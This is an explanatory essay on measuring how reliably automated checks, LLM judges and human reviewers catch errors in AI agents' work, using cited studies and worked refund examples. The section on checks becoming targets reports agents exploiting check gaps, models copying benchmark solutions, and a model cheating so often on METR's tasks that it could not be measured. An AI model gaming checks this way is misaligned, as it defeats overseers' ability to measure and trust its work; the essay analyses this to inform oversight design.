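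These models are obsolete, and stronger ones get more of their work right, which raises the ceiling. But their mistakes may be harder to catch. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs of 17 models and found that F, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's accuracy, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although their measure, the share of passing programs that are wrong, is higher for weaker models. Both results can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right program. With Iyengar's two values of F, about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, compared with about 88% of the weak model's, even though each of the strong model's mistakes is about 20 times as likely to pass.

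A company that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that the old F still applies. If a check gives a score instead of a verdict, the company can raise the pass mark. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 such checks. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. After he adjusted the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. A suite of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark to adjust, so somebody has to write more tests.

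### Models as judges

A second language model can judge work that no test covers, but its verdict may change from one call to the next. Iyengar shows with an invented example that an obvious remedy, taking the majority verdict from several calls, can make the check worse.

Suppose a model's answers are right 40% of the time. The judge always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and each call has a 75% chance of accepting them. The remaining 40% are unpersuasive, and each call has only a 5% chance of accepting them. On average, one call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and the ceiling is

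$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.47}\approx0.561$$

With a majority of three calls, the ceiling falls to about 0.541. With a very large number of calls, the majority rejects all the unpersuasive wrong answers but accepts all the persuasive ones, so F rises to 60% and the ceiling falls to 0.500. The extra calls can't help with right answers, because the judge gives each one the same verdict every time.

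In a second example, each call has a 60% chance of accepting any right answer. Many calls then raise T from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526 even though F rises as before. In general, extra calls lower the ceiling if F grows by a larger factor than T.

With real judges, taking a majority of several calls sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and treated each call as going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one call accepted 93.1% of right answers but also 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority of nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, and the average ceiling hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a majority of nine calls accepted a quarter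 fewer wrong answers than one call did and raised the average ceiling from 0.569 to 0.638. A company has to measure whether repeated calls help on its own work.

A check that accepts about 51% of wrong answers is useful only when the model is already very good. With the MATH-500 rates for one call, accepted answers are about 94% right if the model is right 90% of the time, but only 44% right if it is right 30% of the time. These rates come from data published in 2025, so newer judges may do better. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, still describes the weakness as current, citing QEDBench, a 2026 test in which judges sometimes gave near-perfect marks to plainly false proofs.

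*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts at this job. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any response whose final answer matched the key. The study sorted the problems into three groups by how many attempts the model had needed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics read 100 accepted responses from each group, and two language models judged 1,000 from each.

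| Attempts needed | Accepted responses wrong, according to the mathematicians | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The mathematicians' percentages measure how many of the responses the program accepted were wrong, so they aren't values of F. In samples of 100, chance could explain the difference between 28% and 35%, but not the rise from 28% to 49%. Only one mathematician read each response. The groups also left out problems the model solved every time, so the percentage of wrong responses among all those accepted was probably lower.

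Even if the language models were right about every response they marked as wrong, the DeepSeek model found only about half of the bad responses and the Qwen model about a quarter. Either would have been a poor second check. Many of the responses reached the right number through faulty reasoning. That may not matter to a company that needs only the number, but it matters a great deal if the reasoning is the product, as in a proof or a legal opinion.

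### Code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge

SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as a success if it passes the tests for the issue it addresses. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often project maintainers would accept such changes. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31 to look for false rejects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change.

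The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They would have merged only 68% of these. Many of their rejections must therefore reflect differences of opinion or higher standards than the projects had applied at the time. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

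After this correction, about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests were still unfit to merge. On average, the models' adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without the correction. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good changes by models as often as good changes by people, and that they never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the true share of fit ones is even lower. But METR notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would have made the models look worse by comparison.

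This makes the tests a weak check. Suppose a model's changes pass on 60% of issues and half of those changes are fit to merge. If the tests never reject a fit change, then 30 of every 100 changes are fit and 70 are not. Thirty of the 70 unfit changes pass, so F is about 43%.

This F includes faults that many companies would tolerate in unattended work. Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A user may never notice these faults of style, though they make the program harder to maintain. Claude 4 Opus improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by turning test failures into changes that passed the tests but had poor code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved the quality.

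METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally revises a change after review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic tools. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study is about a year old. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to be rising more slowly than the test scores, but this difference disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best at their release.

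### Tests that reject right work

METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of the 27 issues for which maintainers reviewed failed changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the same benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. The two findings don't conflict much, because OpenAI audited the problems where tests were most likely to reject correct solutions, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 19%.

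In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks can be too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. A separate audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable or had tests that were too narrow. Some tests required the class names the original programmer had used, which a model could only guess or remember from training.

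False rejects usually just mean more attempts. If a check accepts half of correct answers, the agent needs about twice as many attempts. But when the agent has only one attempt, a false reject loses a correct answer. Iyengar used a language model to filter an agent's code changes for 492 SWE-bench issues, and the share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the filter discarded correct changes that the agent had no chance to replace.

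The damage is worse on a task where the check rejects every right answer. T is then zero, and so is the ceiling. An agent that keeps trying until something passes can only end with a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues mentioned this possibility but weren't sure it occurred in practice. The audits suggest that checks sometimes do reject every right answer, or nearly every one. A refund check with the wrong price for one product would reject every correct refund for that product and accept only an incorrect one.

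### When the check becomes the target

The ceiling formula treats F as a fixed property of the check. That is reasonable for mistakes unrelated to the check, such as a miscopied order number. But an agent whose goal is to pass the check, or that was rewarded in training for passing, will tend to produce the kinds of wrong work that the check misses.

Suppose the refund check allows a full refund whenever the agent enters the reason "damaged", but cannot verify that the item was damaged. An agent that keeps getting rejections may try one reason after another until the refund goes through. If its training rewarded completed refunds, it may learn to enter "damaged" on the first try. Trial and error is enough to find this gap, even if no one intends it.

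Let g be the share of wrong work that uses such a gap and always passes, and let $F_0$ be the false-accept rate for ordinary mistakes. The overall rate is

$$F=(1-g)F_0+g$$

If $F_0$ is 1%, nobody uses the gap, and the agent is right 90% of the time, about one in 860 accepted refunds is wrong. If a tenth of the agent's wrong refunds use the gap, F rises to 10.9% and about one in 80 accepted refunds is wrong. A company that measured F before the agent found the gap would not expect the increase.

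Agents can also pass a check by finding the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The copied code may be correct, but a passing result no longer shows that the model can solve a problem when it can't look up the solution.

In an extreme case, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, and that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole. Sol's result depended almost entirely on whether METR counted those runs as failures.

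| How METR scored runs with detected cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating METR failed to detect would inflate even that estimate. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning for the evaluation, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

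If METR had no way to detect cheating, it would have had only the figure of more than 270 hours, about 24 times the one under its usual rule. A company that relies on pass rates alone has the same problem. Hiding the tests from the agent, as StrongDM did with its scenarios, makes them harder to work around. But the agent may still find a gap through repeated attempts, so a company should also limit resubmissions and review any output that passed after many rejections.

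### When a check can replace a reader

Before a company stops reading an agent's work, it needs to measure F on the work that agent actually submits, which requires a collection of the agent's real mistakes. If a check rejects all of 300 wrong refunds, F is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. An agent that is right 90% of the time makes 300 mistakes in about 3,000 refunds, so somebody reliable has to read that many first. Mistakes invented by an engineer are quicker to collect but may be easier to catch than real ones. The company can reuse the collection when it improves the check, but it needs a new collection for a new agent, which makes different mistakes.

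A low average F is not enough if the check misses the most serious mistakes. For example, a check might catch every refund of the wrong amount but no refund to the wrong person. If 99% of errors are wrong amounts and 1% are wrong recipients, F is only 1%, but every refund to the wrong person goes through. The company therefore has to measure F separately for each serious kind of mistake. It also has to decide what the check should cover, since METR's maintainers rejected code for faults that the tests didn't cover.

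The check should also be independent of the agent. Suppose two checks each have a T of 95% and an F of 5%. If they err independently and a refund has to pass both, T becomes about 90% and F becomes 0.25%. For the agent that is right 30% of the time, the share of accepted refunds that are right rises from 89% to 99.4%. If every wrong refund that gets past one check also gets past the other, the second check catches no more wrong refunds and F stays at 5%. The same problem arises when a model checks its own work, or when the checker is a similar model that makes the same errors. Calculating the refund from the order record avoids this problem.

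Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 work on an economics problem in three ways. It produced the most polished result when it worked alone, under strict rules for writing proofs and with no outside check. When OpenAI's Codex tried to refute its claims, the pair found three that were false. Koren's explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't detect. This applies widely, although the example is only an illustration because it covers one problem with one person in charge.

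The required accuracy also depends on whether the company can undo a mistake. Suppose an automatic refund saves 5 dollars of an employee's time and a wrong one loses 100 dollars. Accepted refunds must then be right at least 20 times as often as they are wrong. With the original check, the agent that is right 90% of the time meets this requirement, with odds of 171 to 1, but the agent that is right 30% of the time reaches only about 8 to 1. If the company can recover four out of five wrong payments, the average loss drops to 20 dollars and the required odds to 4 to 1, so even the weaker agent is worth using. But the company has to find the wrong payments before it can recover them, and customers who receive too much money may not complain.

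For an action that would cost 100,000 dollars if it went wrong, such as a change that could destroy the order database, the required odds are 20,000 to 1. Even if the agent is right 90% of the time, F would have to be below about 0.04%. To show this, the company would have to test the check on about 7,000 wrong changes and find that it rejected all of them. It is far easier to keep a backup of the database or deny the agent permission to make such changes.

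## How well human review works, and where it is worth its cost

An automatic check lets some wrong work through, and a company can pay employees to look for it. With an agent that is right 90% of the time and the refund check described earlier, 10,000 requests a day lead to about 8,600 accepted refunds, of which 50, or 0.6%, are wrong. An employee who reviews those refunds will, like the automatic check, accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. The employee can also review only a limited number each day.

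If the employees catch 70% of the wrong refunds, reading everything would cut the 50 errors to 15. At ten minutes per careful reading, this would also take about 180 people working eight hours a day. With fewer people, the queue grows or everyone reads faster, and faster reading probably catches fewer errors.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% catch rate is an assumption. Recent studies of AI-written code mostly count how often people review it or ask reviewers how carefully they work, and neither method measures the share of errors reviewers catch. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In METR's study, maintainers rejected changes that their own projects had merged.

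A company can measure the rate itself by slipping known errors into the queue and stopping them before they take effect. If an employee catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. Another method, which uses real errors, is to have two employees read the same refunds without conferring. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first employee found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests a detection rate of 80%, and the second found 24 of the first's 40, or 60%. The estimated total is

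$$\frac{40\times30}{24}=50$$

Together, the two employees found 46 different errors, so they missed about four. This estimate is too low if the same errors are hard for everyone to see, as they often are.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. It could be especially strong when the machine is usually right, as it is at this desk, where an employee reads about 170 correct refunds for every wrong one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two studies that bear on this kind of review. In 1996, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in 2026, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading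 code and debugging, which are skills a reviewer needs. A company that has its staff produce everything with AI may therefore be weakening their ability to review, although these experiments tested learners, not experienced reviewers.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of review under pressure. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged per month.

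The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and attributed a smaller increase, about 46%, to AI use.

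The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer's load doubled, and AI took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
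| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume have roughly the same starting point, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, so these figures show less written feedback but not how closely anyone looked.

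Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If reviewers were missing more faults, one might expect that share to rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

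He and colleagues read the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held. The rate could have stayed flat because the AI reviewers were good, or because people were reading less of the code and faults went unnoticed. It also doesn't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company may have put its AI label on safer changes, and a growing number of harmless changes would lower the share that were reverted. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

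This was one company, and it shifted to automated review with no limit on its spending on AI tools. Other companies may have managed the same volume differently.

### Less comment on more code

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it.

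The review rate for pull requests with no sign of AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The rate was far lower for 42 "fleet operators", the researchers' term for accounts that submitted at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. It fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by 2026. The later figure was about 40% among repositories active throughout the period, so part of the fall came from a change in which projects were active.

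Human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Multiplying the two changes suggests, very roughly, that people were writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Comments per line might also have fallen because the code was cleaner or because automated tools had already caught the small mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues say the fall only suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

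Reviewers report paying less attention. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more about how review had changed since AI-assisted programming arrived.

| Compared with before | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to keep up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
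| More mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| Less patience and focus | 53% | 19% |
| More often less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| More pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

Interviewees described colleagues who approved changes as a formality, and one said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review." This is *approval fatigue*, in which people facing a long stream of requests start approving them to clear the queue. Some changes also merged before reviewers could look at them, though the survey showed no clear increase in this.

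AI tools have not removed the burden on reviewers. Most respondents said the tools made their reviews better and faster, but those who used them had slightly more trouble keeping up, perhaps because heavy workloads had led them to adopt the tools. Nearly half worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. This creates a risk of automation bias, since a reviewer who sees a list of AI comments may assume it is complete.

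All of this is self-reported, and only 9% of those invited took part. People who were frustrated with review may have been more likely to answer. The interviewees also had unusually heavy review loads. But their accounts fit what He and colleagues measured at a different company.

### The Amazon outages of March 2026

In March 2026, newspapers linked a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site to AI-assisted programming, and Amazon denied much of the story. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives both accounts.

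According to the Financial Times, Amazon's site had four severe incidents in one week. In the longest, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone deleted those words before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

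Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval.

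Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, quoting The Register, reports that Amazon provided no data for an independent analysis, so outsiders can't settle what caused the outages. The two accounts may conflict less over the approval rule than they seem to. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. As reported, that rule depends on which system an engineer changes, so Amazon could introduce it and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI-assisted work.

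In Amazon's own account, a person followed the AI tool's bad advice, so having a human between the tool and the website did not prevent the mistake. A senior engineer who consulted the same outdated wiki might have approved the change too. A reviewer needs an independent way to check what is true, just as the refund check needs the order record. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would have helped whether or not anyone spotted it.

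### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that a share r of accepted work is wrong and that each error costs L. A reviewer catches a share d of the errors, and each review costs c. The average saving per review is d × r × L, so review pays when

$$d\,r\,L>c$$

At the refund desk, r is 0.6%. If d is 70% and a review costs 10 dollars, each review prevents an average of 2.10 dollars in losses when an error costs 500 dollars, so the company loses money by reviewing. When an error costs 50,000 dollars, each review prevents an average of 210 dollars in losses. Reviewing breaks even when an error costs c/(dr), or about 2,400 dollars. The table gives this break-even cost for other values, with each review still costing 10 dollars.

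| Share of accepted work that is wrong | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $100 | $130 | $300 |
| 0.6% | $1,900 | $2,400 | $5,600 |
| 0.1% | $11,000 | $14,000 | $33,000 |

The 11% in the first row comes from the agent that gets only 30% of refunds right. Reviewing its accepted refunds is worth the cost when an error costs as little as 130 dollars. Better agents and better automatic checks both make human review harder to justify, because the reviewer reads more correct work for each error found. Fatigue does too. If it cuts the reviewer's detection rate from 70% to 30%, an error must cost more than twice as much to justify the same wages.

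Quick reviews are sometimes worth their cost. Suppose a glance costs 1 dollar and catches 20% of errors. If each error loses 1,000 dollars, the glance saves 1.20 dollars, which is more than it costs, while the careful review saves 4.20 dollars but costs 10. If each error loses 50,000 dollars, the careful review saves 200 dollars after its cost, compared with 59 for the glance. The danger is that a company budgets for careful reviews of its most serious decisions but its reviewers only glance at them.

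The rule leaves out the cost of false rejects and delay. If a reviewer wrongly stops 2% of correct refunds and each mistake costs 20 dollars in extra work and complaints, that adds about 40 cents to the cost of a review. In software, where other people may be waiting for a change, delay can cost much more.

It also leaves out some benefits. Reviewers may notice a kind of error that nobody had thought to test for. Code review also teaches developers how a system works, which Newman and colleagues' interviewees gave as a reason not to automate it fully. Catching one error can also prevent many others. When an employee spots the first refund made under a misread returns rule, finding it is worth much more than the amount of that refund.

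### Reviewing only part of the work

StrongDM forbids people to review code, while the Debian project's guidelines, according to Newman and colleagues, require human review of every change. A company can also choose which work to review. If the overall error rate is r, and the selected work makes up a share s of all work and contains a share e of the errors, its error rate is r × e/s. Selecting a tenth of the work that contains half the errors would make each review five times as valuable as a review of randomly chosen work.

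A random sample doesn't concentrate errors at all, and reviewing 5% of refunds at random would stop only about 3.5% of the wrong ones. Its use is to reveal that something has gone wrong. If a share q of the work is faulty, the number of items one must inspect to have a probability P of seeing at least one fault is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation for their proposed comprehension audits, in which auditors question AI researchers about work they produced with AI to check whether they understand it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise them, and nobody has yet tried the audits at an AI company.

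At the refund desk, employees might check 100 random refunds a day, at a cost of 1,000 dollars. On a normal day, when 0.6% of refunds are wrong and employees catch 70% of the errors they read, they would have only about a 7% chance of finding two or more errors. If a misread rule raised the share of wrong refunds to 5%, that chance would rise to 87%. The company would probably discover the problem on the first day, after checking little more than 1% of the refunds. But the sample would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic refund.

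Another option is to review the work the model is least confident about. Suppose the fifth of refunds with the lowest confidence contains 60% of the errors. The error rate in that group is then 1.8%, and the break-even point falls from 2,400 dollars to about 800. If the model's confidence doesn't predict errors, the group contains only a fifth of them and is no better than a random sample. The evidence is mixed. In the Princeton tests, most agents could pick out some of their better answers on GAIA but not on the airline tasks. Disagreement between several runs can also show which work to review, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

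Code reviewers also look for signs of trouble outside the model. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written changes. Respondents were more willing to review a change that had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it, though they didn't reject AI-written changes on principle. These signs have become less reliable because AI can write a polished explanation for a bad change. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to review trusted authors' changes less rigorously but now scrutinises every change as if an intern had written it.

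As with automatic checks, a company can accept more errors if it can undo them. Suppose the company discovers and reverses a share u of its errors in time, at a cost of k each. The average loss per error becomes

$$(1-u)L+uk$$

If an error costs 50,000 dollars but the company can reverse 90% of such errors for 100 dollars each, the average loss falls to about 5,100 dollars, and reviewing everything still saves money at the refund desk's error rate. If it can reverse 99%, the average loss is about 600 dollars and review no longer saves money. Holding large refunds for a day before sending the money may therefore save more than adding another reviewer. When an action can't be undone, review has to happen before it is taken. After a separate incident at its cloud-computing business, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to review access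 to the systems that customers depend on. This example illustrates the policy but doesn't include a measured effect on errors.

The simplest choice is to review where the possible harm is greatest. Amazon reportedly does this by requiring two reviews for 335 critical systems. The second review is harder to justify than the first, because if the first reviewer has caught 70% of errors, only about 0.18% of the work is still wrong. A second reviewer who misses errors independently of the first is then worth the cost only when an error costs more than about 7,900 dollars. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 36% of developers said they judged a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it. They considered this helpful, but the survey didn't measure whether it caught more faults.

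A refund desk can apply the same idea by sending every refund above a certain amount to an employee. Some errors are also more likely to reach the employee this way, because a misplaced decimal point that turns 54.04 dollars into 540.40 makes the refund larger. The company should set the limit per customer, not per payment, or the agent could get past it by splitting a refund. For software, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, since a one-line change can take down a checkout page.

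Companies can also reduce the work each review takes. The strategy that Newman and colleagues' respondents most often ranked among the most helpful was to expect authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else. At the refund desk, the agent could show the order record, the rule it applied and its calculation side by side. An employee would then need less time to review the refund, as long as the record comes straight from the database and not from the agent's summary.

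### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some uses, the law requires human oversight whether or not it is worth the expense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output.

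The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others. An ordinary refund desk would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.
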